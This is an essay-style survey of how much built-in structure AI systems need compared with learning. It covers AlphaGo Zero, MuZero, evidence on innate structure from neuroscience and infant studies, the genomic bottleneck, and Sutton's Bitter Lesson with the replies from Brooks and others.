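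Smith and colleagues compared their networks with published results and did not retrain the transformers themselves, so small differences in accuracy mean little. Their finding also concerns classifying photographs, a task that suits convolution. It is still good evidence that convolution is neither necessary nor harmful at large scale. In 2021, MLP-Mixer, a network with neither attention nor ordinary convolutions, came within a percentage point of the first Vision Transformers when trained on the same 300 million images. With plentiful data, several well-tuned designs reached almost the same accuracy. This supports the case for learning on a problem where the built-in assumptions were roughly true. A false assumption could still limit performance, as a straight line does when fitted to a curve.

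### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The methods that had worked in chess failed in Go because a position often has more than 200 legal moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned partly from human games. It also used hand-made input features and a crude policy that quickly played games to the end to estimate who was winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used none of these.

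AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes in the board position and recent history. It outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the current player will win. The network starts with random weights. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move, it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position to one the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates the new position, and the search averages that value into the record of each move along the line.
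2. The program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. It stores the position and the search's visit counts, and adds the winner when the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the proportions of visits and its value comes closer to the actual result.
4. Every thousand training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the production of games.

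At each point in a simulation, the search selects the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average value, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives it, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made nine visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, seven visits and an average value of 0.1, so its total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/8, or about 0.33. Move B has a probability of 0.3, two visits and an average value of 0.3, so its total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/3, or 0.6. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A a higher probability.

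If B turns out well, it may finish with 1,000 of the 1,600 visits. Training then raises the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.625. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better guesses. The loss that training minimises has a term for each target:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

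The first term compares the value with the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's probabilities with $\pi$, the proportions from the search. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million training games, it won all 100 games of a match against that version. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185.

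### What each part was worth

Silver and colleagues also took the system apart, which makes Go the most informative of the four cases:

| Comparison | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|
| No human knowledge beyond the rules, against human games and hand-made features | 327 |
| Residual network, against the older plain convolutional network | over 600 |
| One joined network for moves and value, against two separate ones | about 600 |
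| Trained network with search, against the same network without it | 2,130 |

The human-knowledge comparison is the least controlled. The opponent, AlphaGo Master, had the same kind of network and search but began by learning from human games. It also kept the hand-made features and the quick games played to the end, so the 327 points cannot all be due to human games. In a separate test, the researchers trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Human examples sped up early learning but, at least in this system, produced a weaker player.

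A gap of 600 points corresponds to an expected score of about 97 per cent. The researchers trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. The older design had 12 convolutional layers and the residual one had 20 blocks of two layers each, so the gap reflects greater depth as well as the shortcuts. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the extra depth would have helped little without the shortcuts. Joining the two networks reduced computation, which allowed more search in the same time, but Silver and colleagues think the greater benefit came from making one set of internal features serve both purposes. The joined network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at judging who would win.

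The largest number in the table, 2,130 points, measures the contribution of search, which engineers wrote and the program did not learn. Without search, the network played the move it rated most probable and had a rating of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. The 2,130 points probably understate what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves by imitating search.

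So learning replaced what people knew about playing Go, while choices about the network and the search each changed the program's rating by hundreds of points or more. Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge of Go that was still built in. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The network's input had the shape of the 19 by 19 board, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky soon disagreed about what this short list implied.

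AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order than people do. Beginners learn early about ladders, capture sequences that can run diagonally across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points, which may have made such long sequences hard to learn.

Self-play also left serious gaps. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a freely available program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring KataGo into encircling a group of stones and then surrounding the stones that formed the circle. It otherwise played badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program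 of this type without a computer's help. Even after millions of games, KataGo could not reliably determine whether a circular group was safe from capture. The failure resembles those on SCAN, since excellent performance on familiar kinds of position did not guarantee that the program had learned the general rule.

### What MuZero removed

DeepMind then simplified the system to work in other games. AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and no longer used rotations and reflections of the board. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program that then relied on hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so a learned evaluation had made up for a thousandfold difference in search speed. Stockfish's developers added a small neural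 network in 2020 and deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023, but kept the fast alpha-beta search.

AlphaZero still needed the game's rules to search. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues first described in 2019, learned a world model to use instead. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts the list and reward that follow a given move, and a third estimates the best moves and the value from any such list. The search runs entirely on these predictions. Training only requires the numbers to lead to correct forecasts of reward, value and the moves the search will choose, so they don't have to describe the actual board.

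MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, whose rules nobody had programmed into AlphaZero's kind of search. Its designers still supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in positions simulated during search, and, for board games, the fact that two players alternate with opposite aims. They also chose the tree search, the residual convolutional networks and the division into three parts. They decided that the system would plan with a world model and left only the model's contents to learning.

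That decision helped much more in Go than in the Atari games. In Go, MuZero's strength rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when Schrittwieser and colleagues increased its search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds a move. In the Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations a move, and the trained network played well even when it chose moves with no real search.

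## What brains and infants suggest about built-in structure

AlphaGo Zero learned almost everything it knew about playing Go, but people chose its network architecture and search method. Many researchers think the human brain similarly combines structure specified by genes with content learned from experience, though they disagree about how much comes from each. Evidence from brains shows what one working design contains, but it can't settle what a machine needs.

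### One circuit for the whole cortex

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, planning and language. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it runs the same basic circuit. Under a microscope, it looks much the same almost everywhere, with layers of neurons linked in narrow vertical columns. Mountcastle concluded that visual areas see and auditory areas hear because they receive different signals, which they process in similar ways. If he was right, one learning algorithm could produce most of human intelligence, and evolution could have enlarged the human cortex by adding copies of a unit that other mammals already had.

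The best-known test used ferrets, whose brains are still immature at birth. Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborns so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed with visual input.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported in 2000 that ferrets could see with auditory cortex that had been rewired to receive visual input. The researchers rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the animals to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that the normal side could see, then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went to the light side. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that they would have gone to the sound side if they had experienced the light as a sound. Destroying the rewired auditory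 cortex removed most of this ability but left their response to sounds intact. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart by the width of the stripes, although they needed wider stripes than with normal vision.

Visual input had given the rewired auditory cortex much of the organisation of visual cortex. In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer edges at the same angle sit together, and these groups are arranged around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same pattern in rewired auditory cortex, with individual neurons tuned just as sharply. However, the map was less orderly, with about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex.

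*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) disputes the popular conclusion that young cortex can take on any function. Visual and auditory cortex already have similar circuits for handling signals from the senses, so the ferret experiments may show only that both perform the same general operation. Nobody knows what would happen if the eye's signals went to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. Makin and Krakauer also object that the ferrets never had to use their new sensitivity to angles. But hamsters with similar surgery did have to use theirs, and they could tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones.

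The main objection is right, but it barely weakens Mountcastle's proposal, which was for exactly such a shared operation. It does count against the idea that the cortex is a blank slate, as does evidence from children who have a stroke around the time of birth. Some children with left-hemisphere damage develop normal language using the matching areas on the right, but in most people those areas already help with language. Makin and Krakauer note that most children with extensive damage of this kind have lasting disabilities, which would be surprising if healthy cortex could freely take over the lost functions.

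Cortical areas also differ in their cells and layers. In the preprint *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) points to the dense input layer of the primary visual cortex and the thick output layers of an area that detects motion. Seol argues that AI likewise needs modules with different structures, and compares the transformer to a hippocampus used for every job. The anatomical differences are well established, but Seol concedes that anatomy alone does not reveal what an area computes. The differences could reflect different settings of one algorithm.

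### Counting neurons

If the cortex repeats one circuit, human intelligence might come mainly from having more of it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, tested the idea by breaking brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting them. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that this is about the number expected for a primate brain of that size. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but holds only 19 per cent of its neurons, a similar share to other mammals.

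Primate brains pack neurons densely. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms, while a primate brain with the same number would weigh about 1.45 kilograms. Humans have the largest brain of any primate, and therefore the most neurons, but the human brain has no obvious new kind of part. This is consistent with the view that scaling up an existing design can increase intelligence.

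The total number of neurons does not predict intelligence, though. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, perhaps because the elephant has to control its trunk. Its cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but held only 5.6 billion neurons, against 16.3 billion in a human's, so the location of the neurons clearly matters. The elephant also had about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, compared with about 80,000 in humans, so Mountcastle's columns can't be identical copies across species.

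Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is the simplest explanation of human ability. It is plausibly part of the explanation, but by their estimates humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees (8 billion) or gorillas (9 billion). In 2014 another group, using a different counting method, estimated 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain the difference in ability between humans and pilot whales.

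### Structures outside the cortex

Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex. The cerebellum has a regular circuit quite unlike the cortical one. The basal ganglia help to select actions and learn from reward, and the brain needs the hippocampus to store memories of events. This arrangement looks more like the Common Model of Cognition, with its separate memories and selection of actions, than like one uniform network.

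Brain damage works as a crude ablation. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. For the remaining 55 years of his life, Molaison could barely form new memories of events, although he could still learn motor skills. The rest of his brain never learned to take over the lost function. Children who lose much of the hippocampus early in life also remember events poorly, yet they can learn language and many facts. This is good evidence that separate memory systems matter in people, but it does not show that a machine needs the same division, because a network that never had a hippocampus might arrange its memory differently during training.

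### What animals and infants can do at birth

Some animals need little experience to behave competently. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different shapes, and young raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Innate structure can also be a framework for learning. When rat pups first explore open space, they already have cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places, but the map those cells form depends on where the pups go.

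The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that humans begin with several systems of *core knowledge*, including ones that represent objects, agents, number and space. In one experiment, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-old infants a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. They then removed the block to show either one whole rod or two short pieces. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, apparently because they had expected a single object. Later work found that newborns hearing a series of sounds prefer to look at pictures with a matching number of items over pictures with a very different number, such as 12 instead of 4.

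Some of these abilities develop after birth. Newborns who have watched the moving rod then look longer at a whole rod than at two pieces, as if they had seen two pieces before, so this part of object perception develops in the first months. Other findings have not held up well. Infants had seemed to prefer puppets that helped others over puppets that hindered them, but when dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment together, only about half chose the helper.

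Studies of face perception show how hard it is to separate learning from inheritance. Zador cites a study in which monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred faces when they first saw them. In a 2017 experiment by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the normal face areas in their cortex and looked more at hands. An innate preference may direct attention to faces, and the cortex may then learn what it sees most.

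*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, draws on core knowledge to argue that machines need early-developing knowledge of physics and psychology, along with an ability to build causal models from reusable parts. The paper compares people with a DeepMind network that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. On *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes, the network trained for about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had trained for about two.

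Much of this gap in sample efficiency later closed without built-in knowledge of objects or goals. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, achieved a median score above the human reference across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Like MuZero, it used a hand-designed search to plan but learned its world model. Lake and colleagues had said that the ingredients they listed could be innate or learned.

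### The genome is too small to list the connections

Zador turned the biological case for innate structure into an argument about information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, which makes less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10^14 connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because that is how many yes-or-no choices it takes to pick one neuron out of 10^11. A full list would need

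$$10^{14}\times\log_2 10^{11}\approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

Specifying every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list them all. Mammal genomes must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" or "repeat this circuit".

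The argument also depends on the premise that animals behave competently too soon for learning to explain it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Zador gives an evolutionary reason for this. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the rival's young will die in that month. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance or when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. Zador therefore thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that the rules that pass through this "genomic bottleneck" make learning fast.

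The calculation also supports the learning side. If an adult's brain holds more than a gigabyte of information, the rest has to come from experience or chance. A genome this small could contain a good learning algorithm, a rough plan of the brain and some specific instincts, but not a dictionary, an encyclopaedia and separate instructions for every skill.

Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. They trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, restarted the large network from the reproduced weights, and repeated the cycle. A genomic network with 322 times fewer parameters produced a network that classified 94 per cent of handwritten digits correctly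 before any further training, compared with 98 per cent after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before further training was still 79 per cent.

So a short description can specify a network that works at birth. Evidence that inheriting such a network also speeds up learning is mixed. On a set of small colour photographs, the compressed network started well but then improved at the same rate as a network trained from scratch to the same level. A network that had inherited digit recognition learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. However, when Shuvaev and colleagues passed on only the first layers of the photograph network in compressed form, the new network learned to read house numbers faster than when they copied those layers directly, because general features of images carried over while specific ones interfered with learning.

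### Evolution as a search

A learning-first researcher can accept all this and reply that the brain's innate structure was not designed but evolved through variation and selection. Zador agrees, and describes evolution as an outer loop and learning within a lifetime as an inner loop. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning."

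The reply is effective against the claim that engineers must design the structure themselves, but it does not show that the structure is unnecessary. It also leaves open how much search is needed to find the structure, since evolution worked on enormous numbers of animals for hundreds of millions of years. A researcher who understands what evolution found may be able to copy it with much less effort than finding it again would take.

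The two loops also affect comparisons between children and machines. A language model starts with random weights, while a child starts with the results of evolution, so we should expect the model to need more data. But the child inherits less than a gigabyte of information, whereas GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, take up about 350 gigabytes. That leaves little room for stored facts, so the child's inheritance must be mostly good inductive bias.

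### How much a child hears and sees

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times as many. The models also learn far more facts and languages than any child, so the ratio overstates how inefficient they are at learning one language, but it is still too large to dismiss.

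Children receive far more data if one counts what they see. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^14 bytes to the brain, at least as much data as the text used to train a large model. But much of this data is repeated from one moment to the next, and children born blind learn language well without it. Vision may help explain how children learn about the physical world, but it is a poor explanation of how they learn language from so few words.

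The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ slightly. On the competition's measures, the best entry in the first year, a modified transformer that went through its text hundreds of times, outscored models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to present easy text first, as adults partly do for children, mostly failed. The 2024 winner combined two common training objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. Nobody that year beat the organisers' baselines for learning from text and images together. Scores rose strongly with the compute an entrant used, so for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

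These results show that a network can learn a great deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, without any innate grammar. They don't show that it learns the way a child does, because the winning models saw each sentence hundreds of times, which a child doesn't, and still came nowhere near conversing like a thirteen-year-old. Design still mattered, but mainly through general changes to the network and its training objective.

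Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Lake went further in 2024 by training a model on the experience of one child. The child wore a head camera at intervals from 6 to 25 months of age, producing 61 hours of usable video with transcribed speech, about 1 per cent of the child's waking time. The model learned to give matching internal vectors to pictures and words that occurred together. Given a word and four pictures from the child's world, it chose the correct picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It also recognised some objects in unfamiliar pictures, though only 35 per cent of the time.

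The experiment shows that matching sights with words is enough to begin learning some names for things. However, it covers only 22 categories, and the model received speech as separate written words, so it didn't have to pick words out of continuous sound, one of an infant's harder tasks. Models trained on BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera videos from many children, improved with more footage but did worse than models trained on carefully selected images and text.

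Learning from video may also account for some core knowledge. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a network that had learned to predict missing parts of videos. Given pairs of clips, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, it identified the impossible clip about 98 per cent of the time. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent. By three months, an infant has been awake for several hundred hours, so Spelke's results with four-month-olds do not rule out learning. Abilities in newborns are much better evidence for innate knowledge.

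Animal experiments allow a fairer comparison because researchers can control everything the animal sees. Newly hatched chicks that have seen a single object can recognise it from new angles. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood recreated the chicks' surroundings in a simulation and trained Vision Transformers on images from inside it. The transformers also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so for this ability, at least, they needed no more visual experience than a chick.

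Data can also make up for differences in built-in structure when the goal is to resemble a brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision networks and measured how well their internal activity predicted that of neurons in monkeys. With few training images, convolutional and recurrent networks matched the brain better than transformers did, but the gap narrowed as data increased. The fitted curve for brain activity levelled off at 0.48, where 1 is the best possible score, while the match with the primates' behaviour kept improving. A network can therefore behave more like a primate without its internal activity becoming much more like that of the primate's brain, which is a reason for caution about treating the brain as a blueprint.

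### LeCun and Marcus on innate machinery

In October 2017 LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus debated at New York University whether AI needs more innate machinery. Marcus, drawing on Spelke's work, thought it did. In a paper a few months later he listed ten candidates, including representations of objects, operations on variables, the difference between a kind of thing and an individual of that kind, causality, and a way to weigh costs and benefits. He wanted machines to have a richer starting point for learning facts about the world, rather than have programmers write those facts in.

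LeCun agreed that learning requires some built-in structure, and his own convolutional networks are an example. But he wanted as little as possible, and at a later debate at Stanford he called structure a "necessary evil". He thought a machine that learned to predict what it would see next could discover objects and physics for itself. As evidence, he has often pointed out that infants are about nine months old before they are surprised when an unsupported object fails to fall.

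Marcus also argued, fairly, that AlphaGo Zero had more innate machinery than its publicity implied, since its designers had supplied the tree search. His list has been less accurate as a forecast of what engineers would have to build. Transformers have no dedicated parts for objects, causes or individuals, yet models based on them now handle many tasks that seemed to need such parts, perhaps because they learned equivalents from human writing. Marcus can still reply that the learned equivalents fail in odd ways, as they did on the invented-language tests.

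### What made humans different

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 about why humans became so much more capable than other apes. They wanted to know whether an AI could suddenly surpass the rest of the world. Both used "architecture" broadly, to include learning algorithms as well as the arrangement of parts, so their dispute is not exactly the one between architecture and learning.

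Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts and that evolution had only a few million years to make changes, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He inferred that a few improvements to a general design can have enormous effects, and that a small team might find the right ones. Hanson thought that ability depends mostly on having a lot of good content, such as knowledge, skills and specialised tools, and he admired Cyc for focusing on knowledge. He thought the crucial change in humans was the ability to copy each other reliably, which let knowledge build up over generations.

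They resumed the argument in October 2017. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero's simple design had taken only days to overtake centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go, much faster than Hanson's view would predict. Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that one more was little evidence of how many a general mind would need. He had a point, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can generate all the content it needs by playing, whereas most of what people know about medicine or law can't be obtained that way.

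In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. This favours Hanson's explanation of the human advantage, at least at that age. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's, if a small change in the brain made people much better at learning from each other.

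Language models don't fully fit either position. Their wiring is simple and repetitive, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but they became broadly capable only after absorbing Hanson's accumulated content, in the form of a large part of what people have written. Nobody had to enter it by hand, the way Cyc's staff did. So far, small teams have not produced such models, because the text and computers needed are very expensive.

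### A learning cortex with innate steering

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell gave one of the most complete learning-first accounts of the brain. He argued that the cortex and cerebellum are general learning systems, and that the modules found in adults mostly form through learning. He contrasted this with the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules shaped by natural selection. As evidence for learning, he cited the rewired ferrets, blind people who learn to navigate by echoes, and artificial networks that develop features like those of visual cortex when trained on images. In his account, genes supply the learning algorithms, the overall wiring and a small core of innate circuits that start the learning, for example by drawing a newborn's attention to faces.

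Cannell expected enough compute and suitable training to produce human-level ability without many further discoveries about specific modules. The progress of large networks since 2015 supports this prediction. His evidence from biology was weaker than it looked, because the ferret experiments show similar processing in only two sensory areas.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave the innate part a larger role in a series of essays from 2022. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, cerebellum and part of the basal ganglia, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem takes up about 96 per cent of the human brain's volume. In his account, it starts with no useful knowledge, although its learning algorithms and large-scale wiring are innate and can differ between regions. The steering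 subsystem has specific circuits for things like hunger, pain and social instincts, receives its own crude sensory input, and sends signals that train the rest of the brain.

When a child touches a hot stove, innate circuits in the steering subsystem pull the hand back and signal that something bad has happened. The cortex has meanwhile built a world model that includes the stove. Other parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict the bad signal from the cortex's activity, so that later just thinking about touching the stove triggers a warning, without genes having to describe a stove.

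Byrnes's division can explain how a largely learned cortex coexists with strong instincts, and a genome of the size Zador describes could encode it. It is also consistent with the findings from monkeys raised without seeing faces, if a simple innate detector draws attention to faces and the cortex needs experience to build its face areas. Newborns who match numbers of sounds to numbers of objects are harder to explain this way. The division is itself a cognitive architecture, with a world model, a system that evaluates plans and a separate source of reward, even though learning supplies nearly all the content. Nobody yet knows the cortical learning algorithm it depends on.

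## Sutton's Bitter Lesson essay of 2019 and the replies to it

Engineers don't have to follow biology in deciding how much structure to build into a machine, and AI researchers who argue about that decision mostly appeal to their own field's history. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, which Richard Sutton posted on his website in March 2019. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. His essay is only about a thousand words long, which is one reason people disagree about what it implies.

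### The argument from cheaper computation

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. During a single research project the available compute barely changes, so the easiest way to improve a system is to add what the researchers know about the task. Over a somewhat longer period compute grows enormously, and methods that can use it move ahead. From the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision he draws four observations:

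1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Suppose built-in knowledge lets a system match a general method with a fifth of the compute. If compute doubles every 18 months, the general method running on new machines catches up in about three and a half years, but only if the knowledge-based system cannot use those machines equally well. If both improve at the same rate, the one with built-in knowledge stays ahead. The falling price of compute therefore does not establish Sutton's conclusion without his third observation.

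Sutton grants that adding knowledge and scaling computation need not conflict in principle, but he gives three reasons why they tend to in practice. Time spent on adding knowledge is not available for scaling, researchers become attached to one approach, and added knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use more compute. Only the third reason is about the systems themselves, and a better-organised laboratory might avoid the first two, which are about researchers.

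Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things, and search and learning are the two he knows of that seem to scale without limit. Spelke believes infants start with core knowledge of space, objects and agents, among other things, so Sutton's advice is almost the reverse of what Marcus recommended.

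### History, forecast and advice

Sutton's essay contains a claim about the past, a forecast and some advice. The claim about the past could be true even if the forecast is wrong and the advice is bad.

The essay's history is broadly right but simpler than what happened, since Deep Blue and Harpy both relied heavily on knowledge that people had written.

The forecast depends on conditions that may not last, since compute could stop getting cheaper or useful data could run out. Sutton accepted this in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not apply to the next 70 years.

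Sutton's advice can fail even if his forecast is correct. In his notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen objects that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" but not when. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have crushed a program like AlphaZero in 1997. He offers no evidence, but a rough calculation supports him. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and training it on chess took about nine hours. Going by peak speeds, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed more than 300 years to do as much calculation, so anyone trying to beat Kasparov that year was right to hire a grandmaster to help.

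Short-term work also supports long-term research. The AI researcher Floris den Hengst (2019) points out that practical, domain-specific projects brought the field much of its funding and many of its datasets. Computer vision systems with hand-made features showed how useful data could be before systems could learn the features too. If every laboratory had followed Sutton's advice in 1990, researchers might have had less to scale up in 2012.

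### Whether the lesson covers cognitive architectures

Sutton argues mainly against building in knowledge of a domain, such as chess openings or the sounds of English. A general cognitive architecture contains no such knowledge, so whether the lesson applies to it is a separate question.

Sutton's warning that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run" seems to count against cognitive architectures, since Newell and Simon based the General Problem Solver (GPS) on records of people thinking aloud. But GPS and Soar both worked by search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and Soar's decision cycle could count as a meta-method because it is the same for every task. By Sutton's standard, though, even a perfectly general architecture fails if it gains little from more compute, and faster computers did little to widen what Soar could learn by chunking.

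Sutton proposes an architecture himself. He told Patel that an agent needs four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that predicts how well things are going, a perceptual component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. The agent learns the content of all four parts, but the division into them is Sutton's design. In the essay, he is therefore arguing against parts that contain a person's theory of the world and parts that stop improving as compute grows, not against designing a mind's arrangement in general.

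### Brooks on where the human work went

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into designing networks, choosing training methods, and collecting and labelling data.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network. He thinks that making a network learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in the picture would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label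 enough images for a network to learn the correction. Brooks regards both as ways of putting human knowledge into the machine.

Sutton's essay had already allowed for convolution, describing modern vision systems as using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". This does not fit well with his advice to leave out symmetries, since convolution builds one in. Later results favoured the advice. The Vision Transformer worked without convolution when given enough images, and it did not need the extra compute Brooks expected.

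Brooks was right that the human work had moved, but it moved into designs that work for more problems. The hand-written features of a chess program are useless for recognising speech, whereas researchers designed the transformer for translating text and then used it, with modest changes, for images, sound and proteins. Brooks could fairly say in 2019 that most problems needed their own network design, but that is much less true now. Sutton still sees a need for ingenuity. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided that these scale with computation.

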